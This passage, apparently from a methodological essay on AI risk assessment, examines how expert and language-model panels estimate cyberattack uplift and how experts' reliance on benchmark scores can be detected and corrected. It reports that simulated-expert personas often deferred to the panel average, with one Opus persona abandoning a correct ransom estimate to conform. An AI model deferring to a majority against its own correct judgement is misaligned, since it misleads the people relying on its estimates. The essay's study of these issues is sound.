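Lorenz and Fritz also gave their panels the questions from the Cybench pilot. GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of human group A by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The paper emphasizes this comparison, but a gap smaller than 16.6 points is easy to achieve, since any set of answers halfway between the groups would be 8.3 points from each. GPT-5.1's closeness to group A also means that it must have differed from group B by at least 11.6 points on average. Opus 4.1's answers differed from group A's by 12.8 points and were generally higher.

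The largest gap was on the third task, where the models' estimates ranged from 51% to 61%, well above those of both human groups. The human experts had pointed out that the task's long solving time made it look harder than it was, which Lorenz and Fritz suggest may explain the gap. If so, the experts were correcting for a flaw in the benchmark that the models did not account for.

SaferAI had built its own simulated experts for the eight cyberattack scenarios that had no human panel. A language model wrote five detailed profiles, including a "Red Team Operator" who simulates attacks on large companies. For each question, the estimating model analysed what an AI system able to solve a given benchmark task could do, then gave a probability and checked it for over- and underconfidence. SaferAI averaged the five answers, and a human expert reviewed the results for implausible figures.

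Murray and colleagues report several checks on these simulated experts. The simulated experts' estimates rose with the difficulty of the benchmark task and changed in the expected direction when the attackers became more capable or the defenders better prepared. The trend in their estimates and the reasons they gave also closely matched those of one of the two human groups in the Cybench pilot. Agreement with only one group is hard to interpret, because nobody knows which group was right.

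SaferAI also checked whether the choice of benchmark affected the answers by comparing the estimates that Cybench and BountyBench produced for AI systems with known scores on both. The two estimates for each system were always within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This is useful evidence that the estimates don't depend on accidental features of one benchmark. But a language model that gives hacking exercises too much weight could do so for both benchmarks and still produce similar estimates. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between two methods can't rule out that both are wrong. SaferAI had also used a language model to rank tasks by difficulty on benchmarks that lacked human solving times, so a weakness common to language models could affect both the difficulty scale and the estimates based on it.

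According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the nine human experts in SaferAI's later study. But the simulated experts often predicted much less uplift for quantities such as the number of attackers, and they arrived at a lower total risk. They were also less uncertain than the humans, especially about the most capable AI systems.

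Lorenz and Fritz repeated that study with their own panels. The two projects overlap, since Fritz is also an author of the SaferAI study and some of the personas are adapted from SaferAI's. One question was how many criminal groups would carry out a certain type of ransomware attack with help from AI, if ten would do so without it. For an AI system able to solve the hardest benchmark task, the median human answer was 30 groups. The GPT-5.1 panel's answer was 27 and the Opus 4.1 panel's was 175. Compared with the human answer, these results support opposite conclusions about whether models can stand in for experts. Without the human answers, there would have been no obvious way to choose between the two panels.

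### Five personas of one model

Telling a model to act as a malware analyst or a compliance officer may change its vocabulary more than its judgement. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced all five specialists with five identical "superforecasters", the answers to the pilot's questions moved by only 3.0 points on average with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Opus 4.1. They attributed an average difference of 2.4 points to the personas and 4.8 to the underlying model.

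A question about ransom payments shows how the personas can make the same mistake. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The organisers wanted an estimate of the second figure with AI assistance, and the human experts understood this. But the wording could also mean the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing, which is $165,000. Four of the five GPT-5.1 personas and four of the five Opus personas started from the lower figure. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, all ten started within 6% of $550,000.

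Before that correction, discussion had made the Opus panel's estimates worse. The one persona that had understood the question learned from the mediator's summary that its estimate was much higher than the others'. It lowered its figure from $575,000 to $275,000, explaining that it had been "an outlier on the high side". This brought the panel close to a consensus based on the others' shared misreading.

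Human experts can also defer to a majority, but the simulated experts mention it far more often. Lorenz and Fritz had another language model classify 1,862 written reasons from the human and simulated panels. The panel's average or feedback was cited in 0.6% of the human reasons, 46% of GPT-5.1's and 50% of Opus 4.1's. The simulated experts also mentioned the supplied baselines more often. The written reasons may not be what determined each panel's estimates. The types of reasoning the classifier recorded explained less than 2% of the variation in the estimates after accounting for the panel and the question.

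The effective number of experts among five personas of one model is therefore small. Using several models helps, as the difference between 27 and 175 criminal groups shows, but models from different companies were trained on much of the same internet text. Their identical mistake about the ransom suggests that they also tend to interpret what they read in similar ways.

### What an organiser can do with them

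The ransom question is a good example of what simulated panels are for. An organiser can run a questionnaire through one before the human experts see it, find an ambiguous sentence, correct it and run it again. An organiser can also remove items from a briefing one at a time to see which ones change the estimates, although this works only to the extent that the model doesn't already know the removed information. It is also reasonable for SaferAI to use simulated experts for scenarios that would otherwise have no estimates, provided readers know where the numbers came from.

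Language models can't show how much human experts rely on a test result. Suppose a simulated panel's forecast is 40% with a score in the briefing and 20% without it, and human experts who have read the score also forecast 40%. We can't infer that the humans would have forecast 20% without the score, because the matching forecasts don't show that it influenced them as much as it influenced the model. The human experts might have reached 40% mainly from years of investigating ransomware gangs, in which case they would have forecast nearly the same without the score. An organiser who then used the model's 20% as the experts' prior would discard most of what the experts knew.

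## How can dependence on the results be detected?

The most direct way to learn how much human experts rely on a test result is to show it to some of them and keep it from others. Researchers who cannot do that have to look for indirect signs in the experts' answers and the reasons they give.

### Showing the result to half the panel

One way to detect dependence is to run what economists call an information-provision experiment. An organiser recruits experts before a result is public and randomly divides them into two groups. One group reads the evaluation report, and the other reads something of similar length on another subject. Both groups then estimate the probability that the model has the dangerous capability. Because the groups were assigned at random, a difference between their estimates that is too large to be due to chance must come from reading the report.

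In a hypothetical example, experts who have not seen the result give an average forecast of 10%, and those who have seen it give 30%. In log-odds, these averages are −2.20 and −0.85, a shift of 1.35. If the result has a likelihood ratio of 6, giving it full weight would shift a forecast by the natural logarithm of 6, or 1.79. The experts who saw the result therefore gave it about 75% of its full weight (1.35/1.79).

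The experiment measures only the shift, but the 75% figure also depends on the likelihood ratio, which somebody has to judge. The same shift would mean that the experts had absorbed 45% of the evidence if the ratio were 20, and that they had overreacted if it were 3.

An average of 75% can also come from experts who respond to the result very differently. If three quarters of the exposed experts take full account of the result and say 40%, while the rest ignore it and say 10%, their average on the log-odds scale is again 30%. An analyst who assumed that each expert had absorbed 75% of the result would be wrong about all of them. The organiser can check for this by seeing whether the exposed group's answers are more spread out than the other group's.

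The experiment understates dependence if experts in the unexposed group have already seen the result. If half of them had read about it and reacted as the exposed group did, the gap between the groups would fall by half, and the apparent absorption would drop from 75% to 38%. A famous result that everyone had seen would produce no gap at all, and a careless reader might conclude that the experts were independent of it.

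No published experiment appears to have done this with AI experts and a dangerous-capability result. The closest is a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that they rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. Three texts warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth, included for comparison, was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. The 87 people who continued past the reading became slightly more concerned, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance.

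Field suggests that experts hold settled worldviews and resist changing them. The data are also compatible with a moderate effect that the survey was too small to detect. Assuming an even split, each group had about 22 people, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more between the groups' final answers on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's two answers, which the survey allows, is more sensitive. The texts were arguments that many participants may have heard before, so a new test score might change the same people's views much more.

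### How many experts would it take?

The number of experts needed depends on how much they disagree to begin with. If answers within each group have a standard deviation σ and the true shift is δ, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

With σ = 1.5 and δ = 1.35, both in log-odds, this gives 19.4, or about 20 experts per group.

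The assumed standard deviation of 1.5 may be too low. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasts for a disease outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, which in a normal distribution would imply a standard deviation of about 4. That would raise the number of experts needed to about 140 per group. Experts probably disagree less about whether a model has an ability than about the chance of a rare catastrophe, but nobody knows how much less.

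Some panels are large. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts. They rated only the kinds of risk they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each kind. The table shows the chance that panels of various sizes would have detected a shift of 1.35 if their organisers had split them in half for such an experiment.

| Panel | People | Chance of detection if σ = 1.5 | Chance of detection if σ = 4 |
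|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's later cyber study | 9 | about 20% | under 10% |
| Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 | 16 | about 40% | about 10% |
| Experts in the first biological-risk survey | 46 | about 85% | about 20% |
| First survey by Parry and colleagues | 77 | over 95% | about 30% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, largest group | 163 | over 99% | about 60% |

Most expert panels that link AI test results to harm are therefore much too small for this experiment. SaferAI would have learned very little if it had run the experiment with its nine experts and found no effect.

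Measuring the dependence takes more experts than detecting it. With 20 experts per group and σ = 1.5, the 95% interval around the 1.35 shift is about 0.4 to 2.3, which corresponds to an absorbed share of about a quarter to well over 100%. Estimating the share to within 20 percentage points either way would take about 135 experts per group.

In a Delphi study, the organiser should also use only the first-round answers, because once experts who have seen the test results start discussing their estimates with those who haven't, everyone has been exposed.

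### Asking the same people twice

An organiser who has an expert's estimate from before the result can ask for another afterwards. This requires far fewer experts than comparing two groups, because subtracting each expert's first answer from the second removes the effect of some experts being generally more alarmed than others. If σ is 1.5 and the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.8, the changes have a standard deviation of 0.95. Six or seven experts would then be enough to detect a shift of 1.35, instead of about 40 in two groups.

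Forecasts can also change between the two dates for reasons other than the result. When Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel again after the laboratory trial, its members had also seen one another's forecasts. A comparison group that answers twice without learning the result would show how much people change their minds anyway. Without one, the organiser can shorten the gap to an hour and keep participants from talking, but participants will then remember their first answer and may stick to it to seem consistent, which would make their forecasts look independent of the result.

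*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment that combines repeated answers with a comparison between groups. The 377 participants were members of the American public, with 188 in a treatment called INFO and 189 in one called NOINFO. In each of 160 rounds, they gave a belief about an image, saw a recommendation from an AI system and gave a revised belief. This produced 60,252 usable pairs of beliefs, at a cost of about $10 per person. With this many pairs, researchers can estimate how strongly each individual reacts to the recommendations, which they could not do with only one pair per expert.

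These participants judged 160 images in 40 minutes, and the typical participant gave both answers within seven seconds of a round starting. Experts on dangerous capabilities cannot judge AI models that quickly. But an organiser might ask them for a dozen pairs of judgements about older or fictional models, each pair with a different test result, and so learn which experts hardly react to scores and which rely on them almost entirely.

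### Planting a false figure

If experts are drawing on their own knowledge, they should notice when someone gives them a wrong number. Murray and colleagues tested this with a cybersecurity expert who was reviewing their estimates for a ransomware attack on a smaller company. They sent him twelve probabilities, after altering three and rewriting the supporting reasons to match. They told him that the scenario might contain false values, but not which ones.

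| Step of the attack | Original estimate | Planted estimate | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's data | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for the attacker |

He objected to all three altered figures, each time in the right direction, and Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cybersecurity. One reviewer's results give limited support for that conclusion. Even if he were equally likely to detect any altered figure, detecting three out of three would be compatible with a detection rate as low as 37% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval). Other reviewers might also be less knowledgeable or less careful.

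The published log covers only the three altered estimates, so readers cannot tell how he responded to the nine genuine ones. If he objected only to the altered three, the chance of picking them by luck was 1 in 220. If he objected to six of the twelve estimates, the chance of including all three by luck was 9%, and if he objected to nine, it was 38%. A warned reviewer has good reason to object freely. The alterations were also large, and the smallest drew the mildest response.

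The reviewer suggested 60% for the first step, which is between the original 50% and the planted 85% but, as the researchers point out, much closer to the original. He might have said 60% anyway, or the false figure might have raised his answer from 50%. One person's answer isn't enough to tell which. To find out, an organiser would have to randomly assign reviewers to receive either the true figure or the false one, then compare their answers.

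The planted numbers were also estimates made without AI, so the trial did not measure reliance on test results. A trial that did could give experts a false benchmark score. If experts who read that a model solved 80% of the tasks gave much higher estimates than those who read 40%, that would show the score was influencing their estimates. But giving a false score for a real model deceives the experts, and the score could spread before the organiser corrected it. Using a fictional model avoids this, but experts then have only the score to go on and may depend on it more than they would in a real assessment.

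### Do an expert's answers fit together?

An organiser can look for signs that one expert's answers depend on the results by asking what the expert would conclude from results that did not occur. Ouyang, Eng and colleagues (2024), in *Priors from Envisioned Posterior Judgments*, developed a method of this kind for a medical trial. They described possible results, asked for a best estimate after each, and inferred the prior that best explained the answers, without ever asking for a prior with a range of uncertainty.

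The trial tested an exercise programme for people recovering from a stroke. The researchers wanted to know how much patients' results under ordinary care would change over a year, measured by how far they could walk in six minutes. Ten clinicians considered 16 scenarios before seeing any outcome data. In one, there were no data. In the others, a sample of 10, 30 or 100 patients showed no change, or a gain or loss of 10 or 30 metres. If the expert's prior is a normal distribution, the estimate after each scenario should be a weighted average:

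estimate = (w₀ × m₀ + w × d) / (w₀ + w)

Here *m*₀ is the expert's prior mean and *d* is the change in the sample. The weight *w*₀ increases with the expert's prior certainty, and *w* increases with the number of patients. For example, an expert who expects a loss of 10 metres and then sees data showing no change should answer between −10 and 0. A computer finds the values of *m*₀ and *w*₀ that come closest to all 16 answers. The typical remaining distance between the fitted and actual answers, in metres, measures incoherence.

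The clinicians' first answers had incoherence scores from 1.2 to 21.7 metres. The highest came from someone who had apparently misunderstood the task. Seven of the ten clinicians revised their answers after written feedback. Five of those seven had started at 6 metres or more, and four of the five ended below 4 metres. Some clinicians felt under pressure to change their answers, so part of the improvement may be compliance.

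The same idea can reveal when an AI expert's "prior" already contains the result. In the invented example, a capable model has a 60% chance of passing the test and an incapable one has a 10% chance. An expert with a prior of 10% should therefore give a pass a 15% chance, then go to 40% after a pass or about 5% after a failure. Suppose an expert who has read that the model passed reports a prior of 30%, but gives the same 40% and 5% for the two possible results. A prior has to equal the average of the two later estimates, weighted by the chance of each result, so these answers imply a 72% chance of a pass. If the expert also says that the pass was a surprise, the answers conflict, and a likely explanation is that the 30% already reflects the pass.

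This check needs no second group or earlier record, so an organiser can use it on a panel of any size. But it can fail because of hindsight. An expert who now believes a pass was always likely will say 72%, and all the answers will be consistent. Inconsistent answers can also come from a misunderstanding or poor arithmetic.

Perfect coherence does not prove that a prior is good either. The most coherent clinician, whose score fell to zero after revision, was practically certain that nothing would change and gave the same answer regardless of the data. Ouyang and colleagues therefore call coherence necessary but not sufficient for a credible prior.

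### When a forecast agrees with the result

Close agreement between an expert's forecast and a test result can look suspicious, but a good forecaster should often agree with what happens. One way of ranking experts treats agreement as a sign of knowledge. *Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts’ Beliefs* compares each expert's probability distribution with the distribution that the data alone would support. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which measures how much information is lost when one distribution stands in for another:

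score = KL(data, expert) / KL(data, benchmark)

The benchmark is a deliberately uninformed forecast, so an expert who scores above 1 did worse than someone who knew almost nothing. Four directors of a financial institution forecast the average turnover per employee in the first quarter of 2016 and scored 0.07, 0.56, 1.12 and 2.26. The second and third directors had nearly the same central estimate, but the third was more certain of it and so scored above 1.

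A director could score well either by understanding the business or by secretly seeing the accounts. The analyst therefore has to know what each director had seen before concluding that the one who scored 0.07 understands the business best.

The same holds for AI forecasts. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert who copies a published result lands close to it 95% of the time, and a knowledgeable expert who has not seen it does so 60% of the time. Agreement is then only about 1.6 times as likely if the expert copied the result as if they had not seen it. An analyst who initially put the chance of copying at 20% should raise it to 28% after seeing agreement.

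Extremely close agreement is stronger evidence of dependence. *The copier line* mentions a language model whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, and an independent judgement would be unlikely to match them so closely. Agreement with a mistake is better evidence still. If an evaluator publishes a score and later corrects a marking error, experts whose forecasts match the faulty score have probably relied on it, because their own knowledge of the model would have led them towards the correct one.

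### Errors in common

Researchers can apply that reasoning to whole panels by asking questions whose answers are already known or soon will be. They subtract the true answer from each forecast and check whether experts tend to be wrong on the same questions. To find out whether test scores are the source of these shared errors, they also need a forecast made mechanically from the scores, such as a fitted curve. If experts tend to overestimate and underestimate on the same questions as the curve, they are probably relying on the same scores, or on evidence with the same faults.

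Data for measuring how much forecasters' errors overlap already exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people and 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, but this doesn't show how much their errors overlapped. Thirty-eight questions also give only a rough estimate of that overlap. If two forecasters' errors have a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.7. If the typical correlation on a panel were that uncertain, ten experts could provide as much information as anywhere from 1.4 to 3.4 independent ones. The tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and errors on those topics may be a poor guide to errors about AI.

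In Roger Cooke's 1991 method of expert elicitation, experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions, to which the organiser knows the answers and the experts do not. For each quantity, they give a median and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. For a well-calibrated expert, about one true value in ten should fall outside the range. Cooke's calibration score measures how far an expert departs from the expected proportions, and the organiser gives more weight to experts who score well and whose ranges are narrow.

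Cooke's method scores each expert separately, so the scores do not show dependence between experts. If five experts each miss two of twenty calibration questions, they get the same calibration scores whether their misses are scattered or all five miss the same two, although the second case suggests that they share a source. Organisers who collect these answers could check for shared misses without gathering more data. They would need to allow for some questions being harder, since experts who share no source may all miss a trick question.

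The calibration questions also have to resemble the real ones. Experts may make unrelated errors about last year's ransomware payments and still all defer to the same benchmark when they judge a new model. Unpublished results for older models would be a better source of questions.

A correlation also misses an error that is the same on every question, because it measures only whether errors rise and fall together. Parry and colleagues say that benchmark performance has been outpacing most forecasters' near-term expectations, so forecasts have mostly been too low on benchmarks, though they were too high on the laboratory trial. Forecasters may err in the same direction because they share evidence, but also because they are all cautious or all misread the question.

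### Reading the reasons

The reasons experts write for their estimates are the easiest evidence to get, since most elicitation procedures already collect them. A reader can mark every mention of a real model, a published score or a known incident. Ideally, two people do this separately, without seeing the estimates, and then compare their marks. When an expert writes that current models can already do a task and have caused little harm, as one did in SaferAI's Cybench pilot, the estimate almost certainly reflects that knowledge.

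It is much harder to interpret an expert's failure to mention a result. Suppose that only a third of experts who rely on a known result mention it. If all seven experts in the pilot had relied on one, there would still be a 26% chance that at most one of them would say so. Experts leave things out because they are in a hurry, the point seems too obvious, or they do not realise what influenced them, like the estate agents who followed the asking price but rarely mentioned it.

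Experts also find some reasons convincing because they know the result, even though the reasons don't mention it, as Fischhoff's students did with the historical facts. Careful reading would not reveal this.

Organisers can learn more from the reasons experts give if they also ask which evaluations of the model each expert has read and what scores they remember. They should ask this last, because asking before the estimate would remind experts of results they might otherwise have ignored. The answers show who had seen results, but not how much those results affected their estimates. Experts who have read many evaluations may also differ in other ways from those who have read none.

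A randomised experiment would also show how far to trust experts' written reasons. If the experts who saw the report gave much higher estimates than the others but hardly any of them mentioned it, organisers would know not to assume that experts in other panels were independent of a report just because they didn't mention it.

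## How can dependence be prevented or corrected?

An organiser who reaches the experts before a test result is public can prevent most double counting by having them write down their judgements in the right order. Once the result is public, double counting has to be corrected by calculation, which requires assumptions about how the experts used the result.

### Writing judgements down in order

The organiser first has to define what the experts are judging. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should define and agree on a capability threshold while they design the tests, so that nobody is still debating it when the results arrive. They also want the definition to be clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has passed the threshold. If the definition is vague, an expert can submit a sealed probability for one claim and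 later defend it as the probability of a different claim.

Each expert then records a prior and lists the evaluations they have already read. Next, the organiser describes the new test without giving the score, and the expert estimates how often models with and without the capability would get each possible score. The table continues the invented example of an expert whose prior is 10%.

| Score on the test | Chance if capable | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
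|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 10% | 60% | 1/6 | 1.8% |
| 30–70% | 30% | 30% | 1 | 10% |
| Above 70% | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |

Because the expert fills in every row before learning the score, hindsight can't make the actual score seem less surprising than it was. The organiser then reveals the score. If it was above 70%, the arithmetic gives 40%, but the expert also states a final probability, which may differ. An expert who says 55% is claiming to have further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, and should explain what it is. For example, they may have read the test log and seen the model get past an obstacle in a way nobody had planned for. If they can't name any such evidence, the organiser still has both numbers and can use the 40%.

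The organiser can also give these tasks to different people. Someone who investigates ransomware gangs could supply the prior, and a benchmark specialist could estimate how often each score occurs. The specialist may know everything about the test except this model's score. Neither can then adjust their number to suit the other's. But if the investigator has read that the model passed an older, similar test, the specialist's ratio of 6 may be too high, because a second pass adds less evidence than the first. The specialist therefore needs to know what the investigator has read about the model's earlier results.

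Some experts can't form a sensible view without seeing any results. The organiser can show them part of the evidence and hold back the rest, as a commenter on dynomight's essay *Good if make prior after data instead of before* recommends. The commenter suggests holding back "a little data", but AI tests may require more. Two halves of one benchmark share the same flaws, so a model that has memorised solutions will do well on both, and the reserved half adds little. Reserving a different kind of test is better. For example, OpenAI could have shown a panel Astra's score on ExploitBench and held back its results on the newer browser flaws.

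### Sequential unmasking in forensic laboratories

Forensic scientists have a similar problem. A DNA sample from a crime scene may be degraded or contain DNA from several people, and an analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may see that profile in it. Dan Krane and ten colleagues proposed a remedy called sequential unmasking in a 2008 letter (reproduced with the replies to it in Bioforensics' *Sequential Unmasking*). The analyst first interprets the crime-scene sample alone and records which genetic variants would include or exclude a person. The analyst then compares the sample with the profile of anyone whose DNA is expected to be there, such as the victim. Next, the laboratory calculates how many people in the population would fit what remains. The analyst sees the suspect's profile only after recording that figure. A case manager, who knows all the facts of the case, decides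 what to test and keeps irrelevant details from the analyst.

Under this proposal, analysts could still change their first reading of the sample as long as they documented the change. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too lenient, since a documented change can still be biased. They suggested that analysts also record how confident they are in each part of the first reading. A tentative judgement would be easy to justify changing, but changing a confident one might require a review by another examiner who works blind, or the laboratory might forbid it. Organisers of AI panels could adopt the same rule. For example, an expert might be certain beforehand that a harmless model would almost never score above 70%, then want to withdraw that judgement after seeing a score of 75%. The expert should have to persuade someone who doesn't know the score.

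A suspect's profile, like a benchmark score, can bias the examiner but is indispensable, so Dror and colleagues delay showing it to the examiner instead of withholding it. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved towards this sequence partly because of the Mayfield case, in which it had wrongly matched an American lawyer's fingerprint to one from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Investigators found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error.

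Later versions of the method apply to expert decisions in general. *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) starts from the finding that people can reach different decisions when they get the same information in a different order. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should begin with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. An AI assessor might first read the logs of a model's attempts, then the overall score, and then the developer's verdict, writing down a judgement after each step.

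When keeping biasing information from the main examiner is impractical, a second person can repeat the key judgements without it. *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (2018) calls this blind re-examination. *Contextual Information Management* (2018) describes a New Zealand agency that introduced such checks for bloodstain patterns because they would barely disrupt its normal work. AI developers could do the same by having a colleague from another team repeat the key judgements without seeing the test scores, which the staff who run the tests can't avoid seeing.

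The evidence that dependence is a problem is better than the evidence for any remedy. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, showing an influence of confirmation bias. An experiment in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* closely resembles the case of an expert reading a benchmark score. Participants judged a face as looking more like the culprit's when they believed the software had rated it a closer match, although the researchers had assigned the ratings at random.

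When Krane and colleagues made their proposal, a biologist, Jeffrey Wells, objected that nobody knew how often such bias affected DNA analysis, so laboratories that adopted the method wouldn't know whether it had helped. Krane and colleagues cited eight studies in reply, which another critic, Brent Ostrum, then examined. Several had tested only students. One, with 180 mental-health experts, had found no significant bias, and the two with practising fingerprint examiners had five and six participants. Krane and colleagues answered Wells that it would be foolish to assume that DNA analysts were immune to a bias found in so many other settings. That is a good reason to adopt an easy precaution, but an organiser of AI panels still wouldn't know how much bias it would remove.

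### Blind analysis and climate sensitivity

Particle physicists use a stricter procedure, called blind analysis. They choose and check their methods before they can see the result, which is often hidden by shifting the data by a secret amount. The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab measured the magnetism of a subatomic particle. Two people outside the collaboration kept the exact frequency of the experiment's clock secret until the analysis was ready in 2021. Until then, the physicists could compare their separate analyses but couldn't tell whether the result agreed with theory.

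Blind analysis protects decisions about method, which AI evaluators also have to make. Astra passed OpenAI's test of tacit biological knowledge only if its refusals counted as successes. If the scores had a secret offset, a team choosing how to count refusals wouldn't know which choice would put the model over the cut-off. Blind analysis does less to protect the threshold judgement itself, because the assessors eventually have to know the real score.

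Climate scientists have used older expert opinion as a prior for newer data when estimating climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Annan and Hargreaves, in *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?*, warn that a researcher who already knows roughly what the data show may count them twice, in both the prior and the likelihood. To avoid this, many researchers had treated all values up to some limit as equally likely. Annan and Hargreaves object that this prior is far from neutral. With a limit of 20°C, it gives a 70% probability to a sensitivity above 6°C, which is nothing like what climate scientists had believed. An AI analyst who replaces a suspect expert prior with 50% to be neutral may be making the same mistake.

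Annan and Hargreaves instead used a survey of climate experts from 1995. Critics could say that those experts already knew about the warming of the twentieth century, so updating their opinions on temperature records would count the warming twice. Annan and Hargreaves therefore updated on an analysis of satellite measurements of the Earth's radiation that appeared more than ten years after the survey. The analysis also didn't rely on climate models, which had shaped the experts' opinions, so the two were unlikely to share errors. This gave a 90% range of 1.2–3.6°C. With a much more pessimistic prior, which gave a 15% probability to values above 6°C, the range widened only to 1.3–4.2°C.

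This is a good model for AI panels because it deals with both shared data and shared faults, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity and a 90% range of 2–5°C, so the upper end of the earlier range was probably too low. Climate scientists also had the advantage of estimating the same quantity in 2006 that experts had considered in 1995, whereas an AI expert's opinion from even one year ago concerns different models.

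### Dividing the result out

If nobody recorded an expert's prior, an analyst can try to recover it by dividing the expert's stated odds by the likelihood ratio. With a ratio of 6, a forecast of 40% implies a prior of 10%. Updating that prior on the same result gives 40% again, so if one expert has already taken the result into account properly, the right correction is to leave the forecast unchanged.

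Division becomes useful when someone revises the ratio. Suppose evaluators discover that some of the test's answers had leaked, so that a ratio of 2 is fairer than 6. The expert's estimate then needs to change:

revised odds = stated odds × new ratio / ratio the expert used

This gives odds of 2 to 9, or a probability of 18%. The analyst has to know what ratio the expert used, but doesn't have to ask the expert to imagine never having seen the result.

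A wrong guess about that ratio can cause large errors. Suppose another expert also started from 10% but thought the result was only three times as likely from a capable model as from an incapable one, and so estimates 25%. An analyst who assumes a ratio of 6 recovers a prior of about 5% instead of 10%. If the analyst then multiplies by 6, they get 25% again and the mistake goes unnoticed. But after the leak, the analyst would revise this expert's estimate to 10%, when it should be 18%.

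Published calculations are easier to separate into a prior and the evidence that updated it. *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2020) shows that many estimates from apparently informal methods can be rewritten in this form, which was possible because other researchers had written down their methods. An expert who reports only "25%" provides no method to analyse, which is a strong reason to ask for the likelihood ratio at the same time as the probability.

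### Pooling experts who share a source

An analyst who wants to combine a panel's opinions can treat them as data instead of adopting them as probabilities. This is the approach behind Winkler's work on dependent experts. The analyst asks how likely the experts would be to say 40% if the model had the capability, and how likely if it lacked it. Suppose that their log-odds follow a normal distribution, with a higher average when the capability is present, and that any two experts have a correlation of *r* once the truth is fixed. If one expert with the panel's average opinion would provide a likelihood ratio of *L*, the whole panel provides

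L^m

where *m* is the effective number of experts from Clemen and Winkler's formula. For the five experts who all say 40%, with *L* = 6 and a starting probability of 10%, the answer depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.8 | 48% |
| 1 | 40% |

Nobody has measured this correlation for experts on dangerous AI capabilities, and its plausible values span most of those in the table. So the model is better for showing how much the result depends on the correlation than for producing a final figure.

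Another approach is to identify what the experts all know and count it once. For a yes-or-no claim, the rule is

pooled odds = public odds × (first expert's odds / public odds) × (second expert's odds / public odds) × …

where the public odds are those of someone who knows only the shared information. An earlier example had two experts who had read the same result and also had a private piece of evidence each, with a ratio of 2. Both said 57%. Someone who had read only the result would say 40%, so each expert's odds are twice the public odds, and the rule gives 73%. That is the correct answer, which the plain average missed. To use the rule, an organiser would ask each expert for two numbers, their own probability and the one they would expect from a person who had read only the published report.

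Chen, Fine and Huberman (2002), in *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions*, a preprint of an article published in 2004, tested this idea on students at Stanford. In each round, nine to eleven students tried to work out which of ten letters the experimenters had picked. An urn held three balls for the correct letter and one for each of the others. Each student saw a few draws from the urn, some privately and some in common with others. They then reported how likely they thought each letter was to be correct, and what they thought everyone knew. They earned more if the second report matched another student's.

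The table shows how far the combined forecasts were from the ideal forecast of someone who had seen every draw. A score of 0% is perfect, and 100% is no better than treating all ten letters as equally likely.

| Shared information | No correction | Students' reports of shared information divided out | True shared information counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two draws, seen by all | 157% | 62% | 21% |
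| Two draws, seen by all (repeat) | 205% | 56% | 18% |
| One draw, seen by all | 152% | 43% | 22% |
| One draw, seen by half | 60% | 50% | 44% |
| Two different shared draws | 58% | 66% | 31% |

In three of the five sessions, combining the forecasts without a correction gave worse predictions than having no information, because the group became very confident in whichever letter everyone had seen. In earlier sessions, when students had only private information, the same method had scored 14–28%. Bullen and McKenzie, in *Pari-mutuel information aggregation mechanisms with public knowledge*, found a similar bias in experimental betting markets.

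The correction that used the students' own reports helped in four sessions and did harm in the last, where different students shared different draws. The final column shows what the correction could have achieved if the experimenters had known exactly what was shared, which isn't possible outside a laboratory. The students also had an easy task, since they could see which draws were public. An AI expert who has spent a year reading evaluations may no longer be able to tell what everyone knows from what only they know.

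If an analyst misjudges the evidence that experts share, the error compounds with each expert on the panel. Suppose five experts with no private evidence start from 10%, give the published result a likelihood ratio of 3, and forecast 25%. An analyst who believes the result alone justifies 40% will conclude that each expert privately knows something reassuring. Each expert's odds are half the analyst's, so the rule for combining forecasts halves the analyst's odds five times and arrives at 2%.

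### Asking what the others will say

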